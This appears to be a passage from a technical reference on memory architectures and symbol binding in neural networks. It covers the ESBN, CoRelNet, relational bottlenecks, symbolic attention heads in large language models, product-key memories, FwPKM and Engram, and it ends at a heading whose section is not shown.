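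The earlier ESBN worked without this normalisation, at least on distribution-of-three. Sinha and colleagues used batch normalisation in the encoder and trained for ten times as many passes through the data, and the network scored 99 percent with five training characters. Either change could explain the improvement over 62.0 percent.

Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *VSA-based Positional Encoding Can Replace Recurrent Networks in Emergent Symbol Binding*, reproduced the ESBN's results and tested a smaller variant of their own without temporal context normalisation. It scored 90.0 percent on relational match-to-sample, 84.4 on distribution-of-three and 79.8 on identity rules. They conclude that the normalisation is helpful but not essential. But their variant scored only 52.9 percent on same/different, about chance level.

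### Keys as position labels

If the keys work like symbols, they should not depend on the images stored beside them. To check this, Webb and colleagues plotted the keys of a network trained on distribution-of-three with five characters, using the two directions in which the keys varied most. The keys from each of the first three steps formed a tight cluster, in nearly the same place for training characters and new ones. The network seemed to have learned labels for "first image", "second image" and "third image".

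Part of this result follows from the algorithm. The controller produces each key before it has any information about the image that will be paired with it. It receives only zeros at the first step, and again at the second, because the memory was empty when the first image arrived. Neither of the first two keys therefore varies between problems, however the network was trained. The third key can depend on the images only through the confidence value from comparing the second image with the first, and in this task those two images always differ.

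The keys retrieved from memory are better evidence. When a character from the first row appeared again, they closely matched the keys written in the first three steps, for both new and familiar characters.

Daigavane, Khurana and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Binding in Neural Networks through Factorized Memory Systems*, retrained the network on all four tasks with five characters and found that the written keys seemed to be independent of the image. Their post on the ICLR Blog Track shows the two keys of the same/different task moving apart early in training. In the original algorithm, these keys could not have depended on the images in any case. (The post describes the steps in a different order and calls it equivalent, but in that order the controller would know how well an image matched before writing its key.)

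Carzaniga and colleagues found further evidence that the keys mainly mark positions. They replaced the LSTM with a memoryless feedforward network and, at each position in the sequence, added that position's fixed random vector to the key that the memory returned. This controller scored at least 99 percent on all four tasks in the hardest conditions. Without the position vectors, accuracy on identity rules fell to 66.3 percent, while accuracy on the other three tasks hardly changed.

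The encoder doesn't have to learn much either. When Webb and colleagues replaced it with a fixed random projection, the ESBN scored 93.8 percent on relational match-to-sample and 100 percent on the other three tasks in the hardest conditions. The transformer dropped to about chance on all four. The ESBN only needs different characters to have different embeddings, which a random projection provides.

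### Two columns or an isolated controller

Webb and colleagues argue that the ESBN generalises because its controller can reach the images only through the memory. By this argument, storing keys and values separately is not enough. They contrast the ESBN with the Differentiable Neural Dictionary, the Memory Recall Agent and Dual-Coding Episodic Memory, which also have separate key and value columns but don't isolate the controller from the images.

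Sinha and colleagues compared the ESBN with an LSTM and a simplified Neural Turing Machine, which had no location-based addressing and read from memory by the same kind of matching as the ESBN. On the distribution-of-three task, the simplified machine scored 82 percent and the LSTM 70 percent with 15 training characters, and both scored 28 percent with five. The ESBN scored at least 99 percent in both conditions. They conclude that the structure of the memory was probably the decisive difference. However, the simplified machine's controller also received the image embeddings and had to learn where to write, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory's structure.

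A cleaner test would also pass the image embeddings to the ESBN's controller and leave everything else unchanged. If the network then failed on new characters, the controller's isolation from the embeddings would be the cause of the original network's success. If it still succeeded, the two columns would look more important. Neither paper reports such a test.

The two explanations are connected, because a controller that receives no images needs something else to work with. An ordinary read from a one-column memory would return the image embeddings, whereas the ESBN returns keys from a second column. But the memory could also return only the similarity scores, which wouldn't require keys, roughly as a later network called CoRelNet does. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* likewise attributes the ESBN's success to letting only comparisons between images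 influence the controller.

### Drawing the answer

Choosing from four options is easier than producing the answer, so Sinha and colleagues also asked their network to draw the missing character. They first trained an encoder and decoder to compress and reconstruct all 100 characters, then froze both and trained the rest of the network on the rule, using only three characters and 36 problems. The ESBN drew the right character 99 percent of the time. The LSTM and the simplified Neural Turing Machine always failed, although both had learned the training problems perfectly.

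When the encoder and decoder had never processed the withheld characters either, all three networks failed. The ESBN's accuracy was 7 percent with 50 characters withheld and at most 1 percent with more. It may still have retrieved the right embedding, but its decoder had never learned to draw such characters. In the multiple-choice version, which needs no decoder, the ESBN still scored 99 percent with characters that were entirely new to it. Indirection can therefore let the network apply a rule to new images, but it can't make up for what other parts of the network haven't learned.

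### Simple tasks and exact copies

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simpler than other tests based on Raven's matrices, in which several rules can apply at once and each panel can contain several objects. They also note that the ESBN receives one character at a time, already isolated, so it would need some form of visual attention to pick objects out of a scene.

Webb and colleagues also suspect that the strict division between the two streams may limit which rules the network can learn. The controller can detect that two characters match, but not that one is larger or rounder than the other, so a rule such as "each shape is bigger than the last" would be hard to learn. They suggest encouraging the division during training rather than enforcing it. Such a division may not always be necessary, since *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language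 Models* (2025) reports symbol-like attention heads in models without one.

Another weakness of these tasks is that identical characters match pixel for pixel. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a same/different test with objects at random positions instead of the centre of the image. The ESBN could not learn this version at all, and the paper concludes that it compares whole images rather than the objects in them. Temporal context normalisation could make this problem worse. With only two images, it stretches almost any difference in a feature to 1 and −1, so a slightly shifted copy can look as different as another object.

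*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the rules are also limited to relations among items presented together in one problem, and do not cover chains of inference in which the result of one step feeds into the next. It adds that the ESBN binds variables because its designers built indirection into it. The controller learns how to use the keys, but the memory pairs each key with an image and retrieves the key by fixed operations that work before any training.

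## Rule learning without a two-column memory

Networks without a two-column memory have also learned to apply rules to unfamiliar objects. Some needed far more varied training than the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which learned from two to five characters. But CoRelNet, which has no external memory, learned from equally few characters and did better than the ESBN.

### Filling roles in stories

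In *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to link the roles in a story, such as the poet, with the names that fill them. A program generated short stories about a coffee shop. In one, Alice sits down with Bob, Chris performs as the poet, and Alice and Bob say goodbye. The network received the story one word at a time, followed by a query word for the poet, and had to output "Chris". The events varied from story to story, so most of the six roles had no fixed position. Every word was a random vector of 50 numbers, which gave no hint of its meaning.

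The researchers compared four networks that lack a two-column memory: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, the fast-weight network of Ba and colleagues, and a Neural Turing Machine without links between neighbouring slots.

When training used only six fillers for each role, all four networks did better than chance on new stories with familiar fillers. On stories with unfamiliar fillers, they all scored 0 percent, below the 2.3 percent expected from guessing, because they always answered with a filler from training.

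Chen and colleagues then gave the fillers new random vectors in every story, which made memorising them useless. The fast-weight network and the Neural Turing Machine now learned to answer questions about all six roles, even when they had never encountered the fillers. The LSTM could name only the main character, who always appears at the same point, and the plain recurrent network could answer none of the questions. All the networks were small, with 50 hidden units, and the paper leaves open whether a larger LSTM would succeed.

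To find out where the networks stored the fillers, the researchers trained a linear decoder to recover them from the networks' activity. When the query arrived, the decoder could recover the fillers from the fast-weight matrix and from the Neural Turing Machine's memory, but mostly not from the controllers. The Neural Turing Machine tended to write each role's filler to particular slots and to read those slots when queried about the role, so the slot's position served as a key.

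In a further experiment, each of 1,000 names could fill only three of four roles during training and only the fourth during testing. Both networks with an external memory answered every question correctly. But no network performed consistently well when the end of the story came first. The word before each name was still the same as in training, so the networks must have relied partly on the order of events, which had never varied in this experiment.

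### Dense and sparse training

Webb and colleagues, who designed the ESBN, accept that fast weights and Neural Turing Machines can bind roles to fillers, but object that Chen and colleagues sampled the possible fillers very densely. Training on an endless supply of random vectors covers the whole space that the test fillers come from, so a test filler is new only in that its exact vector has not occurred before.

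Training on five characters is a harder test because a network can solve every training problem by learning only about those five. It will apply the rule to other characters only if something in its design favours that. The images also have 1,024 pixels each, so five of them cover very little of the space of possible images. The Neural Turing Machine did much worse than the ESBN under these conditions, so Webb and colleagues conclude that binding has to be built in when training is so limited.

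The failure of Chen and colleagues' networks with six fillers per role is consistent with this, but they may have failed partly because they had to produce the filler's vector, while the ESBN only had to choose among four options. An earlier version of the ESBN also failed when it had to draw characters that its decoder had never learned.

### Only the similarities

The ESBN's success with sparse training could come from its two columns or from keeping the images away from its controller. Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, built a network that has the second feature without the first. CoRelNet, short for Compositional Relational Network, encodes and normalises the images as the ESBN does. It then compares every image with every other and turns the scores into weights:

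$$R_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, and $T$ is the number of images. A small feedforward network receives only the matrix $R$ and outputs the answer.

Suppose that identical characters score 4 and different ones 0. The patterns ABA and ABB then give

$$R_{ABA} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.01 & 0.50 \\ 0.02 & 0.96 & 0.02 \\ 0.50 & 0.01 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{ABB} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.02 & 0.02 \\ 0.01 & 0.50 & 0.50 \\ 0.01 & 0.50 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

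Other characters with the same scores produce the same two matrices, so once the network can tell the matrices apart for a few characters, it can do so for new ones. It needs no keys to mark the first or third image because each image has its own row and column.

CoRelNet did better than the ESBN on the ESBN's own four tasks. In a test that the ESBN papers lacked, Kerg and colleagues also passed the image embeddings to the part of each network that produces the answer (the controller in the ESBN) and left the rest unchanged. On average across the ESBN and two versions of CoRelNet, accuracy on new characters fell, though only slightly on distribution-of-three. This is the best evidence so far that isolating the answer-producing part from the images matters, and CoRelNet's results show that this isolation can work without a memory.

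The plain dot product also matters because, among embeddings of equal length, it always gives the highest score to an identical pair, even if neither character occurred in training. When Kerg and colleagues multiplied the two embeddings by separate learned matrices before comparing them, the networks generalised much less well. The networks could have recovered the plain dot product by making the two matrices equal, but they did not learn to do so.

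### Relational games

Kerg and colleagues also used a set of tasks called Relational Games, in which the network receives a three-by-three grid of objects, one cell at a time. The networks were trained on shapes made of five squares. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on shapes made of six squares, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would score 50 percent, except in the last row, where it would score 25 percent.

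| Question | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the two objects the same? | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| Are the outer two of three objects in a line the same? | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.9 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Does the top object recur in the bottom row? | 96.2 | 74.3 | 95.9 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| Does it recur there beside two different objects? | 92.2 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 84.2 | 79.1 |
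| Do the top and bottom rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 99.2 | 49.9 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Do the colours match, and do the shapes? | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 80.1 |

The ESBN did worse than a plain LSTM on every task except matching the patterns of two rows, so its two-column memory gave no general advantage here. However, it ran with the settings from its original tasks, and its results on the first task varied widely between runs, so tuning might have helped.

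Matching the rows is the task most like the ESBN's own, because the network has to compare two patterns rather than objects. Only CoRelNet and the ESBN did better than chance on it, which again favours networks that work only with comparisons.

This restriction is a disadvantage in the last task, which requires the network to report separately whether two objects share a colour and whether they share a shape. CoRelNet's matrix has only one similarity score for each pair. If the four possible answers are equally common, a network that can only tell whether two objects are identical would score 50 percent, close to CoRelNet's 47.2. The transformer and the Neural Turing Machine, which both receive the features themselves, did much better. The transformer scored highest, at 89.1 percent, and the Neural Turing Machine was almost as good.

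CoRelNet's success at finding the darker object is surprising, since a dot product is the same in both directions and can't express "darker than". Most cells in that task are blank, so the similarity between an object and a blank cell probably indicates how bright the object is.

### New patterns and distracting colours

Kerg and colleagues then withheld patterns as well as characters from training. In one task, the networks trained on rows of four characters that contained at most two different characters, such as ABAA, and were tested only on rows that contained three different characters. CoRelNet was nearly perfect and did better than the ESBN and the transformer. It could still do the task when either ABAA or ABAB was missing from training, but all the networks did much worse when both were missing.

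Distracting colours were a greater problem. Each character now had a coloured background, and the network had to compare the shapes and ignore the colours. An untrained encoder, which had been good enough for plain characters, did poorly because it treated a change of background as a change of object. Training the encoder was often not enough, and the networks did well only with a strong penalty that pushed the embedding values toward zero.

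When the shapes and colours were separate images, CoRelNet stayed close to perfect even with only two training shapes, while the ESBN and the transformer declined. CoRelNet could learn to ignore the parts of its matrix that involved colours. A relational network can therefore ignore an irrelevant object more easily than an irrelevant feature of a relevant object.

### The relational bottleneck

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* draws the general lesson from these networks. It defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations between objects pass from perception to reasoning. The paper builds on information bottleneck theory, which looks for a compressed representation $Z$ of the input $X$ that keeps what is needed to predict the answer $Y$. The aim is to minimise

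$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction counts against compression. In the same/different task with 100 characters, for example, knowing exactly which two characters appeared takes about 13.3 bits if all pairs are equally likely. The answer takes at most one. A network that receives only the relation has far fewer irrelevant details to learn from.

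On this account, the ESBN and CoRelNet are two ways to build the same bottleneck. When the ESBN compares a new image with its memory, it computes one row of CoRelNet's matrix. The paper, which Webb and Cohen of the ESBN team co-wrote, says that an external memory is neither sufficient nor necessary for the bottleneck.

Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, tested one of the simplest forms of bottleneck. Two networks had to judge how similar two shapes were in size and brightness. One computed the distance between the shapes' embeddings, and the other passed both embeddings to a small feedforward network. The first learned faster and improved faster on sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. Only the first network represented size and brightness along separate directions. Neither network had an external memory,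 so memory can't explain the difference. But the correct answer was itself a similarity, which gave the first network an unusually large advantage on this task.

### The Abstractor

The Abstractor builds a relational bottleneck into a transformer. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, changed what attention returns:

$$\text{ordinary: } \text{softmax}(QK^{\top})\,V \qquad\qquad \text{relational: } \text{softmax}(QK^{\top})\,S$$

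The Abstractor uses learned vectors $S$ in place of values $V$ computed from the objects. In the simplest version, these vectors mark only an object's position. The objects determine the weights, but their features are not part of the output. The vectors in $S$ thus resemble the labels that the ESBN's memory returns.

Because queries and keys come from separate learned matrices, the Abstractor can represent relations that run in one direction, such as "greater than". When trained to sort objects, it learned much faster than a transformer, and faster than a version of itself with ordinary attention. It can also use several attention heads, each with its own queries and keys, to compare features such as colour and shape at the same time.

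The benefit has so far been smaller on ordinary language. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a successor called DAT lowered perplexity on web text from 16.94 to 16.09 in a model with 350 million parameters, with smaller reductions in larger models.

### When transformers learn abstract symbols

An ordinary transformer has no relational bottleneck, but it can learn to use relations if its training data are varied enough. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proved this for tasks built from templates. One template is a short program that sets one variable to 1 and another to −1 and prints the first. The model trains on programs with some variable names and is tested on programs with names that never occurred in training.

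For a very wide transformer with one layer, they proved that the error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ is a constant, and $\delta$ sets how certain the guarantee is. The diversity $\rho$ is high when no symbol is much more common than the others. If a template has one placeholder and training fills it with ten names equally often, $\rho$ is 10. With 1,000 names it is 1,000, which makes the second term ten times smaller. More examples with the same ten names would not reduce that term at all. This fits the contrast between dense and sparse training, although an upper limit on the error doesn't prove that a transformer must fail with few symbols.

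The proof relies on a matrix that records which symbols in the input match, much like CoRelNet's. This matrix is the same for AA and BB but different for AB. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that ordinary fully connected networks, which have no attention, can't generalise to unseen symbols in such tasks however much data they get. In such a network's input, the unseen pair CC has nothing in common with AA or AB, so training on those pairs doesn't teach the network to group CC with AA.

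Adding one number to each attention head made it easier to compare the tokens directly and reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten. This direct comparison is close to the plain dot product that Kerg and colleagues found essential.

Producing an unseen symbol is harder than reasoning about one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy a symbol that never occurred in training, and that a second added number per head can fix this. *To See the Unseen* (2026) attributes the difficulty to training, which makes the embeddings of unseen tokens collapse. It also finds that the earlier fixes have difficulty when a problem contains several unseen symbols, and proposes ways around this. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) extends the original guarantee to classification, where the model doesn't have to produce the symbol.

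### Three kinds of attention head

Large language models learn from highly varied text, and at least one has developed something like the ESBN's reads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on patterns of random tokens. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third. For instance, after "lamp river lamp" and "cloud fork cloud", the model should continue "shoe tree" with "shoe". It was right 95 percent of the time.

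Three kinds of attention head do most of the work:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, find the earlier token that matches the third one. They return mainly its position in the example, so that "lamp" and "cloud" both become something like "the first item".
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use the earlier examples to predict which of these abstract labels comes next.
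- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, use the predicted label to find the actual token, here "shoe".

The first step resembles the ESBN's read, which compares contents and returns an abstract label. The last step goes from label to content, which the earlier version of the ESBN could also do. The model's heads compute the labels and add them to the vectors that later layers read, rather than writing them to a separate memory.

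To test whether these heads cause the answer, the researchers copied their outputs from one prompt into another. In the abstract version, "lamp river lamp" became "river lamp lamp". The third token stayed the same but now repeated the second token instead of the first. If a head carries the abstract label, copying its output should make the model continue the other pattern. The first two kinds of head had this effect. Swapping the tokens while keeping the pattern identified the retrieval heads.

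Disabling the strongest heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. When the researchers disabled other heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to have the same effect. The labels are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular tokens.

### What makes the heads emerge

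Attention already keeps keys separate from values, so the transformer arguably has a form of indirection built in. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small models from scratch. The models received one complete example of ABA or ABB and the first two tokens of another, and had to supply its last token.

The standard transformer developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. To measure how much a model relied on an abstract rule, Li and Webb averaged its internal activity at the third token separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average from the model's activity and added the other while it processed a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed to the other rule's answer.

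More varied training data raised the flip rate, from close to 0 percent with 200 different examples to 100 percent with 100,000. With two rules, the rate was 5 percent for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and nearly 100 percent for 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for the 100-token vocabulary to 95 percent.

A model can do well on familiar data without such a mechanism. When each token in a small vocabulary always played the same role in training, the model was almost perfectly accurate on similar prompts, but it failed when the tokens swapped roles, with a flip rate near zero.

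Li and Webb took these measurements when a model first became accurate. With small vocabularies, much longer training raised the flip rate too. The flip rate also depended on model size. With 50 tokens, a model with 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0 percent when it first solved the task, while one with 0.5 million had a flip rate of 96.2 percent. The small model probably lacked the capacity for the less abstract solution, much as Park and Yang's memory learned the shapes of digits when it couldn't store every pixel.

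Changes to the architecture made little difference when training used 10,000 tokens. A transformer whose queries, keys and values were identical still reached a flip rate of 100 percent. A fully connected network with no attention also did, although it needed about twice as many training steps. In a second task, the models received pairs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall" and had to output the word paired with Bob. Both a transformer and a fully connected network reached 100 percent.

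Li and Webb's test tokens came from the same vocabulary as the training tokens, and only their combinations, and sometimes their roles, were new. The result is therefore consistent with the proof that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols. The flip rate is indirect evidence of binding, especially in the fully connected network. It shows that one change to the internal activity can switch the rule for many different tokens, but Li and Webb say it is still unknown how the fully connected network implements the rule.

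These studies narrow Webb and colleagues' claim that binding has to be built in. Llama3-70B learned binding from ordinary text, and Li and Webb's models learned at least part of it from varied examples, even when their keys and values were identical. When models train on only a handful of characters, the evidence still favours a built-in restriction to comparisons between objects. But CoRelNet imposes that restriction with a single matrix of similarities, so a two-column memory isn't required even in this test, which Webb and colleagues prefer.

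## Product keys and hashed lookups in language models

Designers have also added lookup memories to language models. These are much larger than the memories of the agents and rule-learning networks and have a different purpose. They are designed to let a model hold more facts, or more of a long text, without much more computation for each token. Product-key memories use a column of keys and a column of values, like the Differentiable Neural Dictionary. Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses the tokens themselves to find its rows and does not use its keys in the search.

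### Two short lists instead of one long one

A memory with a million slots normally has to compare each query with a million keys. Neural Episodic Control (NEC) avoided this with a kd-tree, but such a search can miss near neighbours. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) adds that an approximate index is awkward when training keeps changing the keys, because the index has to be updated too.

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, devised a search that is both fast and exact. They built each key by joining two half-keys, one from each of two lists. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys each can be combined into a million keys, and each key has its own memory slot and value. If a full key has 512 numbers, the two lists hold 512,000 numbers, whereas a million separate keys would need 512 million.

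To read, the memory splits the query $q$ into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$. The score of the key made of half-keys $c_i$ and $c'_j$ is then a simple sum:

$$s_{ij} = q_1 \cdot c_i + q_2 \cdot c'_j$$

Suppose the memory has to find the two best keys. The first half of the query scores 5, 3 and 1 against half-keys a, b and c, and the second half scores 4, 3.5 and 0 against x, y and z. The memory keeps the best two from each list and adds their scores, which gives 9 for ax, 8.5 for ay, 7 for bx and 6.5 for by, so the best two keys are ax and ay. The search can skip c because any key that contains it scores lower than the two keys that have a or b in its place.

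With product keys, finding the best 32 of a million slots takes 2,000 comparisons with half-keys and 1,024 additions. The memory then reads from those 32 slots with the usual softmax.

The drawback of this saving is that training can't move one key without moving many others, because each half-key belongs to 1,000 slots. Lample and colleagues nevertheless got better results with product keys than with separate keys.

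The model reads this like any two-column memory, but gradient descent writes both columns during training, and they stay fixed afterward. Because they are slow weights, they can hold facts from the training text but not the name of a character who appeared a page ago.

Lample and colleagues replaced a transformer's feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token separately, with the memory. On 28 billion words of news, a 12-layer transformer reached a perplexity of 17.7 and a 24-layer one reached 16.0. With a single memory of 262,144 slots, the 12-layer model reached 15.6 and ran about twice as fast as the 24-layer model.

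An ordinary feed-forward layer already separates keys from values, so that separation doesn't explain the gain. The layer compares its input with one set of weights (the keys) and uses the results to mix a second set (the values). *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes attention, feed-forward layers and product-key memories with the same formula. Lample and colleagues changed the size of the store and the share of it that each token uses.

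### Rewriting the values while reading

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, turned both the keys and the values into fast weights, which are updated as the model processes text. Their layer, FwPKM, searches its memory in the same way as a product key memory, but it splits the text into chunks, usually of 512 tokens, and updates the memory after each one.

For every token $t$, slow weights compute a query $q_t$, a value $v_t$ and a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The memory has 262,144 slots and returns $\hat{v}_t$, a mixture of the values in the eight best. The score for each half of a key is $-\log(0.001 + \text{distance}^2)$, and the softmax turns this into an inverse distance. The weights thus follow NEC's kernel, down to the constant, except that the memory multiplies the results for the two halves. The gate then mixes the retrieved value with the token's own:

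$$o_t = g_t\,\hat{v}_t + (1-g_t)\,v_t$$

At the end of a chunk of $C$ tokens, the layer measures how well its reads predicted the value of the next token:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{C-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_t\, \lVert v_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t \rVert^2$$

The memory uses the next token's value as the target for each query because a language model has to predict what comes next. When a similar query occurs later, the memory can return what followed the earlier one. In the ablation tests, pairing each query with its own token's value instead did more harm than any other change.

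One step of gradient descent on this loss rewrites the values. If $w_{t,i}$ is the weight of slot $i$ in the read for token $t$, and $n_i$ tokens read that slot during the chunk, its value $V_i$ changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t g_t\, w_{t,i}\,(v_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t)$$

Suppose a single token reads two slots with values of 2 and 6 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The read returns 3. If the target is 7 and the gate is 1, the error is 4, so the values rise by 3 and 1, to 5 and 7. The same query now returns 5.5. A second write with the same target would raise the result to about 6.4.

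The gate controls both reading and writing, so the more the model relies on the memory for a token, the more that token changes the memory. Zhao and Jones examined the gates while a model processed a Wikipedia article about their company, Sakana AI. The article was not in the model's training text. In a lower layer, the gates were high for nearly every token. In a higher layer, they rose mainly for rare names, including Llion Jones's own.

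### Keeping the slots in use

A sparse memory can collapse, with nearly all queries going to the same few slots. FwPKM counters this with a second loss, which changes the keys. The layer averages the weight that each half-key receives over a chunk, which gives a list of shares $\bar{p}_i$ for each of the two lists, and then moves the half-keys to reduce

$$L_{\text{addr}} = \sum_i \bar{p}_i \log \bar{p}_i$$

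added up over both lists. With only two half-keys, shares of 90 and 10 percent give −0.33, and equal shares give −0.69, the lowest possible value. A single query can still put all its weight on one slot, since only the average over the chunk has to be even.

In one test, Zhao and Jones dropped this loss and let the reconstruction loss train the keys as well as the values. The share of slots in use over 32,000 tokens fell from 32 to 12 percent on one set of long texts and from 28 to 8 percent on another. The model also recalled details less accurately.

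FwPKM updates both its keys and its values as it processes input. It writes new content to the slots whose keys are already closest to the query, and changes the keys only to spread use more evenly across the slots. NEC instead adds a new row, with the query as its key.

### A fast-weight matrix with separate slots

The write rule is close to the delta rule of DeltaNet, which reads what a key currently returns and stores only the difference. To see this, collect the weights for one token in a vector $w_t$ with 262,144 entries, of which only eight are not zero. If the rows of the matrix $V$ are the stored values, the read is $V^{\top} w_t$. Apart from the averaging over tokens, the write adds

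$$g_t\,\big(v_{t+1} - V^{\top} w_t\big)\, w_t^{\top}$$

to $V^{\top}$. The sparse vector takes the place of DeltaNet's key, and the gate takes the place of the write strength.

The sparse vectors also reduce the interference that limits DeltaNet. Two of them are orthogonal whenever they share no slots, so most pairs of tokens need not interfere. Each layer can also hold far more, since its values contain 134 million numbers, whereas a 64 by 64 DeltaNet matrix contains 4,096.

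*Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (2026) combines fast weights and slots in another way. Its model keeps a fixed number of attention's keys and values and learns how to refine a few of them instead of always dropping the oldest. On associative recall, it reached 99 percent accuracy in fewer passes through the training data than transformers that attend to the whole context.

### Finding a number in a long story

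Zhao and Jones trained small 12-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. The baselines used Gated DeltaNet in every layer, full attention in every layer, or a mix of Gated DeltaNet and either full attention or attention to the last 512 tokens. The researchers then added FwPKM to three layers, or added FwPKM to two of those layers and an ordinary product-key memory to the third.

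In the main test, the model read a story containing five hidden facts, each linking a four-character code to a six-digit number, and had to give the number for one of the codes. The stories were 4,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long. The memory was updated only after the model had read the whole story.

After one reading, models that combined FwPKM with Gated DeltaNet, with or without the short attention window, often found fewer than 10 percent of the numbers. A second reading raised this to more than 50 percent in many cases, and further readings to more than 70 percent. This may be because, as in the worked example, one write closes only part of the gap between the old value and the new one when a read draws on several slots.

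The models with FwPKM still recalled numbers from inputs of 128,000 tokens, 32 times the training length. Full attention deteriorated quickly beyond 4,000 tokens, even though Zhao and Jones used a standard method to adapt it to longer texts. However, FwPKM's best results depended on reading the story up to four times, which multiplies the computation needed for reading.

Another test shows more directly that updating the memory helps. Zhao and Jones let models read long documents in consecutive pieces without clearing the memory, then repeated the test with the fast weights frozen. Perplexity rose significantly on the long documents and much less on a collection of short educational texts. The rest of the model stayed the same, so the updates must have caused the difference. But the test doesn't show whether a memory with one column would have done as well.

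The benefit of FwPKM depends on what else the model contains. When the model had unrestricted full attention, FwPKM's gates settled near zero and perplexity hardly improved. Zhao and Jones then limited attention to 512 tokens for 90 percent of training, and the model used the memory more.

### Slow training and short retention

Adding three FwPKM layers to the Gated DeltaNet model increased its size from 112 to 519 million parameters. Because the memory is sparse, the number of parameters used per token rose only from 112 to 116 million, and the amount of arithmetic hardly changed. Training still slowed from 54 to 19 samples per second, which Zhao and Jones blame on sparse-update code that is less well optimised than attention code. A dense fast-weight network in the same three layers ran at 46 samples per second.

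The memory also loses stored information. In a further test, a model with frozen slow weights processed four million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, mathematics and medicine. Its predictions improved for each field after it processed that field's texts, but the gain was often lost as it processed the next fields. Separate slots reduce interference between tokens but can't prevent it when later texts reuse the same slots.

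### Engram: looking up phrases by their tokens

Engram is based on the observation that much text consists of fixed phrases and names, which a model could look up instead of computing. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales". Earlier research found that a language model needed about six layers to identify the person. After the first two layers, its representation of "Wales" still described the country.

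At each token, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". It then applies a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each sequence into a row number in a table. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so different sequences sometimes share a row. Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, because two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in all eight. It then joins the 16 rows into one vector $e_t$.

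The same phrase can matter more in one sentence than in another, so Engram compares the result with the model's current vector $h_t$, which reflects the wider context:

$$k_t = W_K e_t, \qquad v_t = W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)\cdot\text{norm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

A small convolution mixes neighbouring tokens into $\alpha_t v_t$, and the layer adds the result to the model's vector. The norm function rescales each vector to a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the vector's dimension, so the gate depends on the angle between the vectors. With 2,560 dimensions, and before any learned rescaling, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07.

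Engram's equations contain a query, a key and a value, but its tables have only one column, so it is not a two-column memory as this reference uses the term. The model computes both the key and the value from the same stored vector. The hash chooses the rows before the model compares the key with the query, so the key can only scale the result. The search does not use similarity, so two phrases with the same meaning but different words lead to unrelated rows. The tables are slow weights, which do not change at run time.

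The tokens alone determine which rows the layer looks up, so a computer can fetch those rows before the layer needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in main memory instead of on the graphics processors, which slowed the model by at most 2.8 percent.

### Replacing experts with a table

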